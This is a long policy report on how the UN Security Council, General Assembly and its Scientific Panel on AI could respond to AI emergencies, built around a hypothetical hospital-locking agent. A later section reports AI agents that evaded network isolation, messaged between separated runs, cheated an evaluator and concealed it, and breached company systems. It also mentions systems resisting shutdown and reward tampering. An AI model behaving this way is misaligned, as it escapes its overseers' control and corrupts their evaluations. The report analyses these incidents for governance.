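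If the Assembly is not in session, it can meet in emergency special session within 24 hours of a request, with at least 12 hours' notice to members. The request can come from a majority of UN members (currently 97 of 193) or from the Council. A Council request needs nine votes, up from seven before the Council was enlarged in the 1960s. As United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) explains, this vote counts as procedural, so the country that has just used its veto cannot veto the session.

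By August 2024 there had been 11 emergency special sessions, seven at the Council's request and four at the request of the Assembly's members. They dealt with wars, occupations and, in the Congo, a peacekeeping operation. None dealt with a disease or a technology. Most of the Council's requests followed Soviet vetoes, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Deadlocks and Uniting for Peace*. But the first followed British and French vetoes over the Suez crisis in 1956.

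The 24-hour rule matters less than it once did because the Assembly can now usually take up a crisis in its regular session. In the UN's early decades, it met only from September to December. Members can also resume an old emergency session. United Nations University's *Reference table* listed the tenth, on Palestine, and the eleventh, on Ukraine, as still open, although neither would be a natural place to discuss an AI agent.

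An ordinary special session, under Article 20 of the Charter, also needs a request from the Security Council or a majority of members. It does not require a veto or a threat to the peace, but it tends to be slow to convene. The special session on COVID-19 opened in December 2020, almost nine months after the WHO declared a pandemic.

Whichever kind of session it holds, the Assembly can only recommend action to states in such a crisis. United Nations University says the 1950 resolution created a procedure but no new powers. A recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a country that loses the vote can ignore it. In December 2017 the United States vetoed a Council resolution on the status of Jerusalem. Three days later the Assembly adopted its own resolution by 128 votes to 9, with 35 abstentions, according to a UN table. The United States still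 opened its embassy in Jerusalem the following May.

### The hospital case with and without American consent

Suppose the American developer's agent in the hospital case is running on rented computers in Brazil. Kenya writes to the Council under Article 35 on Monday, and the Council meets on Tuesday. Nobody at the meeting knows whose agent it is, because the developer will not find out until Friday. Members can do little more than ask every government to question its AI companies.

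By the following Monday, Kenya's allies on the Council know enough to draft a resolution. The draft finds a threat to the peace. It orders the United States to make the developer hand over its logs and help stop the agent, and it orders Brazil to disconnect the computers.

| Action | If the United States agrees or abstains | If the United States votes no |
|---|---|---|
| Meet and hear witnesses | Possible | Possible with nine votes |
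| Issue a presidential statement | Possible if no other member objects | Not possible, since all members must agree |
| Investigate under Article 34 | Possible with nine votes | Normally blocked |
| Order the American government to act on the developer | Binding with nine votes | Blocked |
| Order Brazil to disconnect the computers | Binding with nine votes | Blocked, though Brazil can act under its own law |
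| Recommend action through the Assembly | Possible, though the Council would normally go first | Possible with a two-thirds majority |

The table assumes that no other permanent member casts a veto.

A resolution would require American consent, but it would be less necessary once the United States agreed, since the American government did not need the UN for its June order against Anthropic. A resolution would help mainly with other countries. It could oblige Brazil, and any country the agent moved to next, to shut down the computers the agent was using. The United States might want such a resolution if an American developer had lost control of the agent.

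Without American consent, the Council could still make the evidence public, and it might find a way to investigate. Under Article 27, a country that is party to a dispute must abstain from decisions on settling it peacefully, so Kenya could argue that the United States had no vote on an inquiry. The United States would probably reply that Kenya's dispute was with a company, and the Council has rarely enforced this rule. In 1959 the Council sent a fact-finding group to Laos over Soviet objections by treating the decision as procedural. That is a weak precedent for demanding a company's logs, and any group it sent would still need American permission to enter the United States.

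A veto would move the matter to the Assembly. Since 2022, the Assembly's president has had to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto. *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026) covers the debates that followed vetoes on Gaza and the Strait of Hormuz. The Assembly could also act faster under the 1950 resolution and recommend that all states disconnect the agent. Brazil might welcome this recommendation as political cover. But it would have no legal force in San Francisco, where the passwords and logs would still be.

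### The emergency platform

After the slow response to COVID-19, Guterres looked for a way to bring people together without going through the Council. In March 2023 he proposed an "emergency platform" for complex global shocks, meaning crises that affect many countries and several parts of life at once. The platform would be a set of agreed procedures, with no permanent staff or building. The Assembly would give the Secretary-General standing authority to activate it when a shock was large enough, once he had consulted governments and the presidents of the Assembly and the Council. He could then convene governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and independent experts, and ask each for specific commitments.

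The platform would have suited an AI emergency in some ways. Guterres listed large-scale disruption in cyberspace among the shocks it might cover. The platform could not have ordered an AI company to do anything, but he could have used it to bring the company and the affected governments together without anyone first having to determine that there was a threat to the peace or win a vote.

The Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024, kept the concern about global shocks but dropped the standing authority. Action 54 asks the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response, within his existing powers and in consultation with member states. The words "emergency platform" do not appear in it. The Pact also defines a complex global shock as an event with severe consequences for a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population. Locked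 hospitals in three countries would not meet that definition, so even a platform based on it might have opened only after the agent had spread much further.

### Whether anyone has requested one

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have formally requested an emergency session on AI, in the Council or the Assembly. The most similar requests came from private experts. In September 2024, The Millennium Project's *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (2024), with 230 signatories, asked for a special session on the transition to AGI. A second open letter followed on 16 March 2026. The Club of Rome announced it as *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026), but the letter itself, The Club of Rome's *Open letter to the President of the UN General Assembly*, asks for a "special session". Neither letter could start the emergency procedure,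 because the request has to come from the Council or from a majority of member states.

The Council has met on AI several times, but those meetings were planned in advance. France arranged the 23 September 2026 meeting while it held the presidency. Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI* reported the plan about a week before the meeting, when the date was not yet public. On 24 November the Council discussed AI and drones in war, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

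On 21 July, 64 days before the September meeting, OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. Any of the Council's 15 members could have asked for an urgent meeting during that time. Australia, which had no seat, could have written to the Council under Article 35 once it learned of the Medicare break-in. Albanese was in New York the day the Council met, and he announced the break-in at a press conference.

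## What the Security Council has done on AI since 2023

By early December 2026 the Security Council had held five formal meetings on AI or on new technology more broadly. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency that month chose the subject each time. None of the meetings appears to have led to a resolution on AI. Members have also discussed AI informally, in settings where the Council takes no decisions.

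| Date | Who arranged it | Subject | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security | None |
| December 2023 (informal) | Albania, United Arab Emirates | AI, hate speech and disinformation | None |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | AI and international security | None |
| 4 April 2025 (informal) | Greece, France, South Korea | Safe and trustworthy AI for peace and security | None |
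| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | AI and international security | None from the Council |
| 2 September 2026 (informal) | Security Council | Practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict | None |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Safety risks of frontier AI | None |
| 24–25 November 2026 | Latvia | Resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change | None from the debate; an expert group first met that month |

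The closest thing to an agreed Council text on AI is a presidential statement of 21 October 2024, which Switzerland drafted and which covers science and technology in general. It is the only presidential statement in Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which lists the Council's documents on AI up to August 2025. Members undertook to consider scientific advances more systematically, particularly those that affect peace and security, but did not say what they would do if one of those advances went wrong.

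### The meetings of 2023 to 2025

Britain called the first meeting less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, while preparing to host the first AI safety summit. The speakers were Guterres, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who later co-led the assessment of 24 countries. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI. Zeng suggested that the Council set up a working group to give members technical experts to consult. Russia's representative thought the discussion belonged in specialised forums and might take years.

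Russia has kept to that view. According to Security Council Report, Russia is concerned that the Council might pre-empt the results of separate UN talks on cybersecurity and autonomous weapons. Other members also prefer to discuss AI in the General Assembly, where security is only one of the issues.

The United States arranged the second formal meeting in December 2024, the last full month of the Biden administration. Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired it, and Guterres and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li briefed the Council. By the next formal meeting, nine months later, the US government had come to oppose centralised international control of AI.

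The April 2025 meeting, which came between those two, was an "Arria-formula" meeting. Any Council member can host one and invite outside speakers, and participants don't have to negotiate an outcome. Several participants wanted peacekeeping missions to use AI for early warning. One noted that the Council had sometimes told its committees to review new technologies and the threats they pose, and suggested that the whole Council could do the same. Another stressed national sovereignty and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' politics.

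South Korea made a high-level open debate on AI the main event of its Security Council presidency in September 2025. The plan was public by 29 August, and the concept paper South Korea sent to the United Nations is dated 18 September. President Lee Jae Myung chaired the debate. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the expected speakers as Guterres, Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University. The United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)* records that David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, warned that the world was about to be "flooded with super-powerful AI" and called for resilience. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the debate as part of a wider UN effort that month to assess AI and consider possible curbs on it.

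On 31 December, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI and international security. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, it recognised both the technology's potential and the risks of using it irresponsibly. The statement does not commit the Council, because the four members could publish it without the agreement of the other 11. They may have expected a presidential statement to fail. Slovenia's term on the Council also ended that day, which left no time to negotiate one.

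### Why the Council met in September 2026

The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the Council's first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired it.

The meeting took place 74 days after OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether France called it because of the attack or had planned it anyway for the General Assembly's high-level week, when leaders and ministers gather in New York.

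The timing suggests that much of it was planned. South Korea had held its AI debate in the same week a year earlier, and France is not known to have asked for an urgent meeting over the summer.

The speakers included Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, which suggests that the attack did prompt the meeting. But Delangue is French and runs a well-known AI company, so France might have invited him anyway. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that France wanted an AI meeting during its presidency and the summer's events influenced its subject.

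On 14 September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to governments and AI developers asking them to act urgently through international forums. The same day, Trump called warnings that AI threatened humanity a hoax, Tiền Phong reported. In the General Assembly's general debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

### What the four speakers asked for

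Bengio spoke as co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel. According to the Egyptian news site El Balad, he said that AI agents had recently done things that would have been crimes if people had done them, and that some had tried to hide their actions. He named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. In his view, AI companies are choosing to race each other, and governments should not leave such decisions to them.

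Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it with human intentions, monitor it and keep it safe (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). OpenAI did not clearly meet that standard, because three days before he spoke, one of its agents had got past a restriction during training.

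Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI might match what he called a country of geniuses in data centres within a year or two, possibly sooner. He considered the risks serious enough for the Security Council, not just economy or technology ministries. He said Anthropic would slow its work as far as necessary, but that no company could manage the risks alone. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported these remarks.

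Their requests overlapped, and some of them concerned things that governments had already begun.

| Request | Speaker | Closest arrangement at the time |
|---|---|---|
| A common definition of an AI incident | Bengio | The OECD's voluntary reporting framework |
| International reporting of incidents | Bengio, Altman, Amodei | Separate rules in the EU, China and California |
| Secure channels for warnings about new threats | Altman | The UN directory of contacts for cyber incidents |
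| Common standards for testing models | Altman, Amodei | Tests by national AI safety institutes |
| A way for states to verify what frontier models can do | Amodei | The EU's power to evaluate models offered in its market |
| A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons | Amodei | The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the weapons but does not mention AI |
| Agreements that promote AI that is safe by design | Bengio | None |
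| More transparency from the AI industry | Delangue | Voluntary reports such as OpenAI's in August |

Incident reporting had the broadest support and would also be the most useful in an emergency. Altman wanted systems for reporting and classifying incidents quickly and accurately. His company had taken 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in.

Amodei's list, summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), starts with the narrow agreement that states would find easiest to accept, because almost all of them have already renounced biological weapons. But the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a promise about AI would be just as hard to check, which is probably why he also asked for verification.

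Delangue disagreed with the others about the main danger. He worried less about powerful AI itself than about its unequal distribution between attackers and defenders, between large companies and everyone else, and between strong and weak states. He pointed to his own company's use of a Chinese model during the attack. He also complained that news coverage of another incident had frightened people unnecessarily by describing AI as if it were human and illustrating the story with science-fiction images.

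The executives' companies would benefit from some of what they proposed. Common standards would also apply to OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitors, and small companies could find them harder to meet. Hugging Face hosts models that anyone can download, so it gains if governments see wide access as a form of defence. These interests are a reason for governments to write the details themselves. Altman made a similar point when he told the Council that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions. The companies' interests don't make the proposals wrong, and Bengio, who had no such product to sell, also supported international reporting.

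### How the governments answered

France and Britain were the most receptive of the permanent members. Barrot said the development of AI must keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control its risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He wanted countries to write rules together within the UN, strengthen safeguards and build a global mechanism for governing AI. He compared the situation to the beginning of the atomic age, but that precedent suggests a global mechanism could take years to create. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, 12 years after the first atomic bombs.

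Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave the protection of their people to private companies. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists his three priorities for governments: having frontier models rigorously tested, being able to see what AI companies are doing, and strengthening their defences in case testing fails. To see what companies are doing, he wanted governments to take up the leading companies' offers of access. At home, too, his government still depended largely on the companies' cooperation. He said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and work towards a single set of global principles and standards.

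The United States rejected global rules for AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the speed of AI progress was no reason to pause development "or to constrain it with new global governance structures", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He added that dialogue, in the Council or elsewhere, must not move towards global governance.

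He did see a role for governments. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that he described American policy as including work with frontier companies on testing, clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for security flaws, and guidance on how existing law applies to harmful uses. He said Americans would regulate through their own elected representatives and other countries should do the same. That approach would be little help to Kenya in the hospital example.

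China's ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised "certain major Powers", apparently meaning the United States, for using monopoly to keep their technological lead. He said that dividing countries into rival technology camps would lead to incompatible standards and endanger everyone's security. He called for open-source AI and for technology giants to accept legal regulation and public oversight. The Indian Express reported that he also asked for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation. But China was no more trusting than the United States. Ten days earlier, its minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new cyber threats and called for tighter government control of AI.

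Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, but he wanted each state to choose its own controls. He said international dialogue should be inclusive, consensus-based and held between governments. A consensus rule would let any participant block an agreement, so Russia would have something like its Security Council veto in talks outside the Council.

Five governments gave their positions on frontier AI at the meeting. The American and Russian governments, which agree on little else in the Council, both wanted the rules to be national. China and the United States were further apart in tone, but both had an interest in avoiding an accident between them. Two days later, in a separate meeting outside the Council, they agreed to set up their incident channel, which was the most concrete step that week.

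The meeting does not appear to have led to a resolution, a presidential statement or a new body. No member appears to have circulated a draft either.

### The counter-terrorism statement and the November debate

AI had come up in another Council negotiation earlier in September. On 11 September, members met to mark 25 years since the attacks on the United States. They were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism, the first in five years, after reportedly tense negotiations over references to particular groups and wording on new technology (Global Issues). It is unconfirmed whether the statement was adopted or whether it mentions AI. Any mention would presumably concern terrorists' use of AI, and so would not cover an agent that escapes from a company's tests.

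Latvia devoted its first Council presidency, in November, mainly to new technology. Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency* quotes Latvia's ambassador, Sanita Pavluta-Deslandes, who said early in the month that the Council did not intend to create global rules for AI and that this task remained with the General Assembly. The remark may have reassured the United States and Russia before the debate, but it also meant that Latvia, the debate's organiser, had ruled out the kind of international framework that Barrot had asked for in September.

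Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, was to chair the debate on 24 November. According to WAM's *Security Council to discuss technology's role in conflict resolution, international security* (2026), it would cover the use of new technology in work ranging from early warning and mediation to peacekeeping and post-war recovery. That focus moved the Council back towards armed conflict and away from safety at AI companies.

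Guterres described three risks to peace: the military use of AI, disinformation and an "uncontrolled race" driven by business interests and rivalry between states (Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*). He repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. He also asked countries to set up direct communication channels to prevent miscalculation and escalation, according to the Iranian news site Javan Online. The US–China incident channel would be one such channel if the two governments finished setting it up.

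The debate ran into a second day because countries outside the Council could also speak. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reported that India worried about terrorists using AI and about manipulated data that could mislead decision makers. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia calls for continued human oversight over AI advances at UN* reported that Saudi Arabia wanted the capabilities, limits and risks of AI systems to be disclosed. The Saudi envoy was speaking mainly about military technology and oversight in general, but responders would need that sort of information about an escaped AI agent. No resolution or presidential statement is known to have followed.

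Latvia and Greece created an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November, Global Issues reported. It resembles the working group that Zeng suggested 40 months earlier. The Council already had similar informal groups on women, peace and security and on climate. These groups help members share expertise and prepare for negotiations, but they cannot give orders. It is too early to judge whether the new group will follow frontier AI or concentrate on drones and other battlefield technology.

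### Five gaps in the Council's work

In a September paper written before the French meeting, the NYU Center on International Cooperation identified five gaps to explain why the Council's growing interest in AI had led to so little action.

First, the Council lacks structured access to technical expertise. Bengio was able to explain loss of control to members on 23 September because France had invited him. If an agent had escaped the following week, members would have had no regular way to ask him or the Scientific Panel for an assessment. The expert group could help fill this gap, but monthly or quarterly meetings would be too slow in an emergency unless members could also reach the experts between meetings.

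The second gap is in the Council's work on particular countries, which takes up much of its time. The center finds that members do not consistently consider AI in that work. For example, a fake recording of a rebel leader might end a ceasefire, yet the Council could discuss the conflict without asking who made the recording or how widely it spread. Guterres warned in November that a fabricated voice or video could derail a peace process.

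Third, existing mechanisms have trouble establishing who is responsible. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' own developer identified them. If a developer stayed silent, the Council could end up debating an attack without knowing who was behind it.

The fourth gap is uncertainty over when an AI event would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39. The fifth is that the Council has been slower than other parts of the UN to apply AI to its own work. It could use AI more to prevent conflicts, mediate, run peace operations and monitor sanctions.

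The center expects the fifth gap to be the easiest to work on. The permanent members are developing military AI and will resist limits on it, but they have less reason to object to better early warning for peacekeepers. Most of the Council's recent activity fits this prediction. The informal meeting of 2 September dealt with practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict, as did much of Latvia's debate.

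This work is useful to peacekeepers, who may avoid an ambush because software has analysed satellite images quickly, but it does little for the hospitals. In the hospital case, the Council would need to know whose agent had done the damage and whether it could lawfully order someone to stop it. Those are the third and fourth gaps, where the Council has made the least visible progress.

### Can debates build rules?

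The center argues that the Council's debates matter even when they end without a decision. When states keep using a concept such as "meaningful human control" in the Council, in Assembly resolutions and in response to the Secretary-General's reports, the concept may gradually become part of customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. Customary law forms when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. A government's speech in the Council can be evidence of that belief.

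Kratsios's warning about drift implies that he also thinks talk can turn into rules. If Council debates had no effect, the United States would have little reason to object to where they might lead. So the American objection gives some support to the center's account of how norms develop, but not to its hope for such norms.

Human control is the best candidate for such a norm. Bengio, Altman and Russia's representative endorsed it in the Council on 23 September. The next day in Washington, Xi said China and the United States had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Two months later, India and Saudi Arabia called for human oversight. A government would now find it hard to argue in public that AI should operate without human control.

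But the speakers meant different things. India was talking partly about weapons, while Altman meant the ability to monitor and restrain advanced models. Russia added that every state should define the controls for itself. Kenya could not learn from such a rule what it could demand from the United States.

International law also poses an obstacle, because a state that objects clearly and persistently while a customary rule is forming is generally not bound by it. The United States has been building a record of such objections. In September 2025 it objected in the Council to centralised control of AI, and in February 2026 Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Trump and Kratsios repeated the position at the UN in September. Many leading developers are American, so a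 rule that exempted the United States would miss many of the companies it was meant to cover.

The Americans objected only to global institutions and control, and they readily agreed with China to exchange warnings about incidents. If both countries regularly sent such warnings and other governments copied them, states could develop a common practice without a global regulator. That practice would become customary law only if states also came to see the warnings as a legal duty. So far there is only a promise to build one channel, which is far short of a general practice. The pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic do not count towards a customary rule either, because customary law depends mainly on what states do.

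The Council's experience with climate change suggests how long this might take. Britain called the first debate on climate and security in April 2007. Members formed an informal expert group in 2020, and in December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution to make climate risks a regular part of the Council's work. Twelve members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it.

The debates had some effect before then. In a 2017 resolution on the Lake Chad region, the Council recognised that climate change was contributing to instability there. It could agree on the danger in one region, though it later failed to agree on a general rule. AI could enter the Council's resolutions in the same way, perhaps first in the mandate of a peacekeeping mission that faces drones or fabricated videos. A rule for AI developers whose agents escape would be harder to reach by that route, because the Council has no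 mission in places like San Francisco, where such developers are based.

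## The General Assembly's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

Russia and several other Security Council members would rather discuss AI in the General Assembly, where all 193 states have a vote and none has a veto. The Assembly has created two standing bodies on AI: the Scientific Panel, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue, which brings governments together. In principle, they could help with the assessment and convening steps of a response, but the Assembly did not design either for emergencies. The Panel's members had been in office for only five months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

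### Two resolutions and a compact

The Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States drafted it to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would also help poorer countries develop. The resolution encouraged systems that let users and outsiders report AI incidents. China led a second resolution, adopted in July 2024, on helping developing countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Both resolutions passed without a vote and are not legally binding.

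The idea of a scientific panel came from a temporary group of experts that Guterres convened in 2023. In September 2024 the group proposed a body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). Days later governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact for the Future, in which they agreed to create a panel and a dialogue.

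Governments needed another 11 months to settle the details. Oweke, a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the Panel was run and more say in nominating its experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Most governments agreed that technology companies should not influence the Panel, but they could not agree on detailed working principles and adopted a vague text.

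The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025.

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and share good practice |
| Who takes part | 40 experts, appointed for three years in a personal capacity | All member states, with companies, researchers and civil society |
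| Meetings | As the Panel decides | Once a year, for up to two days |
| Output | An annual report, and thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary | A summary by the two co-chairs |
| Reports to | The Dialogue every year, and the Assembly up to twice a year | The 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact |
| Money | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions | The same |
| Limits | No policy prescriptions, no military AI | No power to regulate or enforce, no military AI |

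The Assembly gave neither body its own budget. It invited governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, and wanted the contributions to be public.

The exclusion of military AI could hinder the Panel in an emergency. The Panel could examine the agent that locked the hospitals, but not the chatbot that reportedly mistook a Chinese ship's cargo for nuclear parts, because the US military was using it. If nobody knew whether an attack came from a company's agent or an army's, the Panel's members might first have to argue about whether they could investigate it.

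### Choosing the 40 members

Anyone could apply to join the Panel, and more than 2,600 people did. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Guterres then recommended 19 women and 21 men, with no more than two people of any nationality.

The Assembly had adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 it voted on the appointments, approving them by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate argued that the Panel went beyond the UN's authority. Euronews (2026) reported that Guterres called the appointments a "foundational step" towards a global scientific understanding of AI.

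The list that the United States opposed included two American nominations, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows UN negotiations. The Panel started work despite the American vote. But many of the companies whose incidents it might have to explain are American, and it cannot expect much help from the US government in getting information from them.

On 3 March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio also leads the separate International AI Safety Report, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

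Critics question the Panel's independence. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but the founding resolution does not require the UN to publish the disclosures. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* criticises the Panel's first report and organisational documents for not addressing its independence from industry or governments. Independence matters more for a brief on a single incident than for a broad annual report, because a member might have to judge their own employer or a competitor.

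### The Preliminary Report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), in Geneva on 6 July, four months after its first meeting. By comparison, the IPCC takes six or seven years to produce an assessment. The report is meant to be updated during the year, with briefs on new developments as they arise.

The Panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous AI were lacking and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions," its members wrote, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. They also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have changed by the time they have it. UN India's *AI explained* says that many developing countries depend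 on AI systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit.

One of OpenAI's agents had entered the Australian health portal 18 days before the Geneva presentation. The Panel could not have cited the case because OpenAI had not yet disclosed it. An assessment based on existing research can only cover publicly disclosed incidents.

### From the attack to the brief

The Panel published an unedited version of its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Leaders were gathering in New York for the Assembly at the time. Bengio briefed the Security Council two days later.

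*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, traces the agents' behaviour back to May. During OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests, agents bypassed network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They eventually compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems without a human directing the individual steps.

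The Panel treats this as a case of misalignment, in which a capable system consistently acts towards a goal that conflicts with what people intended. A more competent system makes fewer errors that come from missing knowledge, but greater competence can make misalignment worse because the system gets better at pursuing the wrong goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes this passage of the brief.

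Training can produce such goals unintentionally. Suppose a developer trains an agent to find security holes, and a scoring program grades each attempt. If the agent earns full marks by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of finding the hole, training reinforces that behavior. Researchers call this reward hacking, or reward tampering if the agent alters the scoring program itself.

Bengio said three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also found that several layers of protection had failed at once, including network isolation, the handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) identifies the neglect of basic cybersecurity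 as the immediate lesson. The more serious concern it raises is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

They reviewed methods from fields such as aviation and nuclear power that governments could adopt, but made no recommendations and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was. They noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The same problem affects Gomez and colleagues' fourth criterion, which requires checking for related incidents at different companies.

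In an emergency, governments would need a usable assessment within about a day. The Panel's brief came 72 days after the attack began, but the Panel was responsible for only part of that delay. It relied on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports after 46 days, and the brief followed 26 days later. The Panel might have drafted faster, but it could have done little about the first 46 days because it has no power to demand a company's logs.

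The Panel has no published rule for urgent assessments either. It can issue a brief whenever it thinks one is necessary, but the founding resolution sets no deadline, names no event that would trigger a brief, and gives governments no right to request one. The United Nations' *FAQ* calls the Panel an "early-warning system" without explaining how it would issue a warning. The WHO's director-general, by comparison, can convene an emergency committee of outside experts under the health regulations. The committee for COVID-19 first met 22 days after the WHO learned of the outbreak.

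The Panel could improve on this without asking the Assembly. Its leaders already have to write its rules of procedure, and it may create working groups and consult outside experts. For example, a few members could stay on call and issue a first assessment within a day, with a list of what they did not yet know. This assessment would be rougher than the September brief, and Oweke notes that briefs already get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The members also live far apart and mostly meet online. The group would still need an agreement with the main AI developers about access to their records.

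### Misalignment or poor security?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel blamed the wrong party, because the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. In their view, harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. They see the incident as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight that happened to involve an agent.

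Tucker and colleagues also object to the Panel's language. The Panel's members explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand and did not imply a humanlike mind, but they also wrote that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward in order to benefit the group. Tucker and colleagues say an agent's written reasoning shows only which text was plausible given its training and context, so investigators should not take it as evidence of intent. Similar complaints had begun in July. According to Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, many observers saw OpenAI's description of an "unprecedented" incident as an attempt to shift the blame from executives and engineers to the AI.

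Tucker and colleagues would rely more on legal liability, which does not require anyone to accept a disputed theory of catastrophe. The Panel discussed liability but pointed out that courts would have trouble establishing causation, defining reasonable care and dealing with losses too large for one company to pay.

The Panel also faulted OpenAI's security, so the two sides are closer than the criticism suggests. They disagree about whether better security would be enough. In Britain's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment. This gives the Panel some support, because isolation might contain such an agent but would not remove the tendency. But the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a company that knows its agents behave this way has more reason to isolate them properly.

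Responders need to predict early in an emergency what the agent will do next. The Panel's account of the agent's behaviour is useful for this, even to someone who rejects the word "misalignment". The argument about blame can wait until the emergency is over, since a lawsuit might make the next developer more careful but would come too late to help the hospitals.

### The first Dialogue in Geneva

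The Global Dialogue opened with a meeting in New York in September 2025 and held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the figures as over 170 countries and 4,200 participants.

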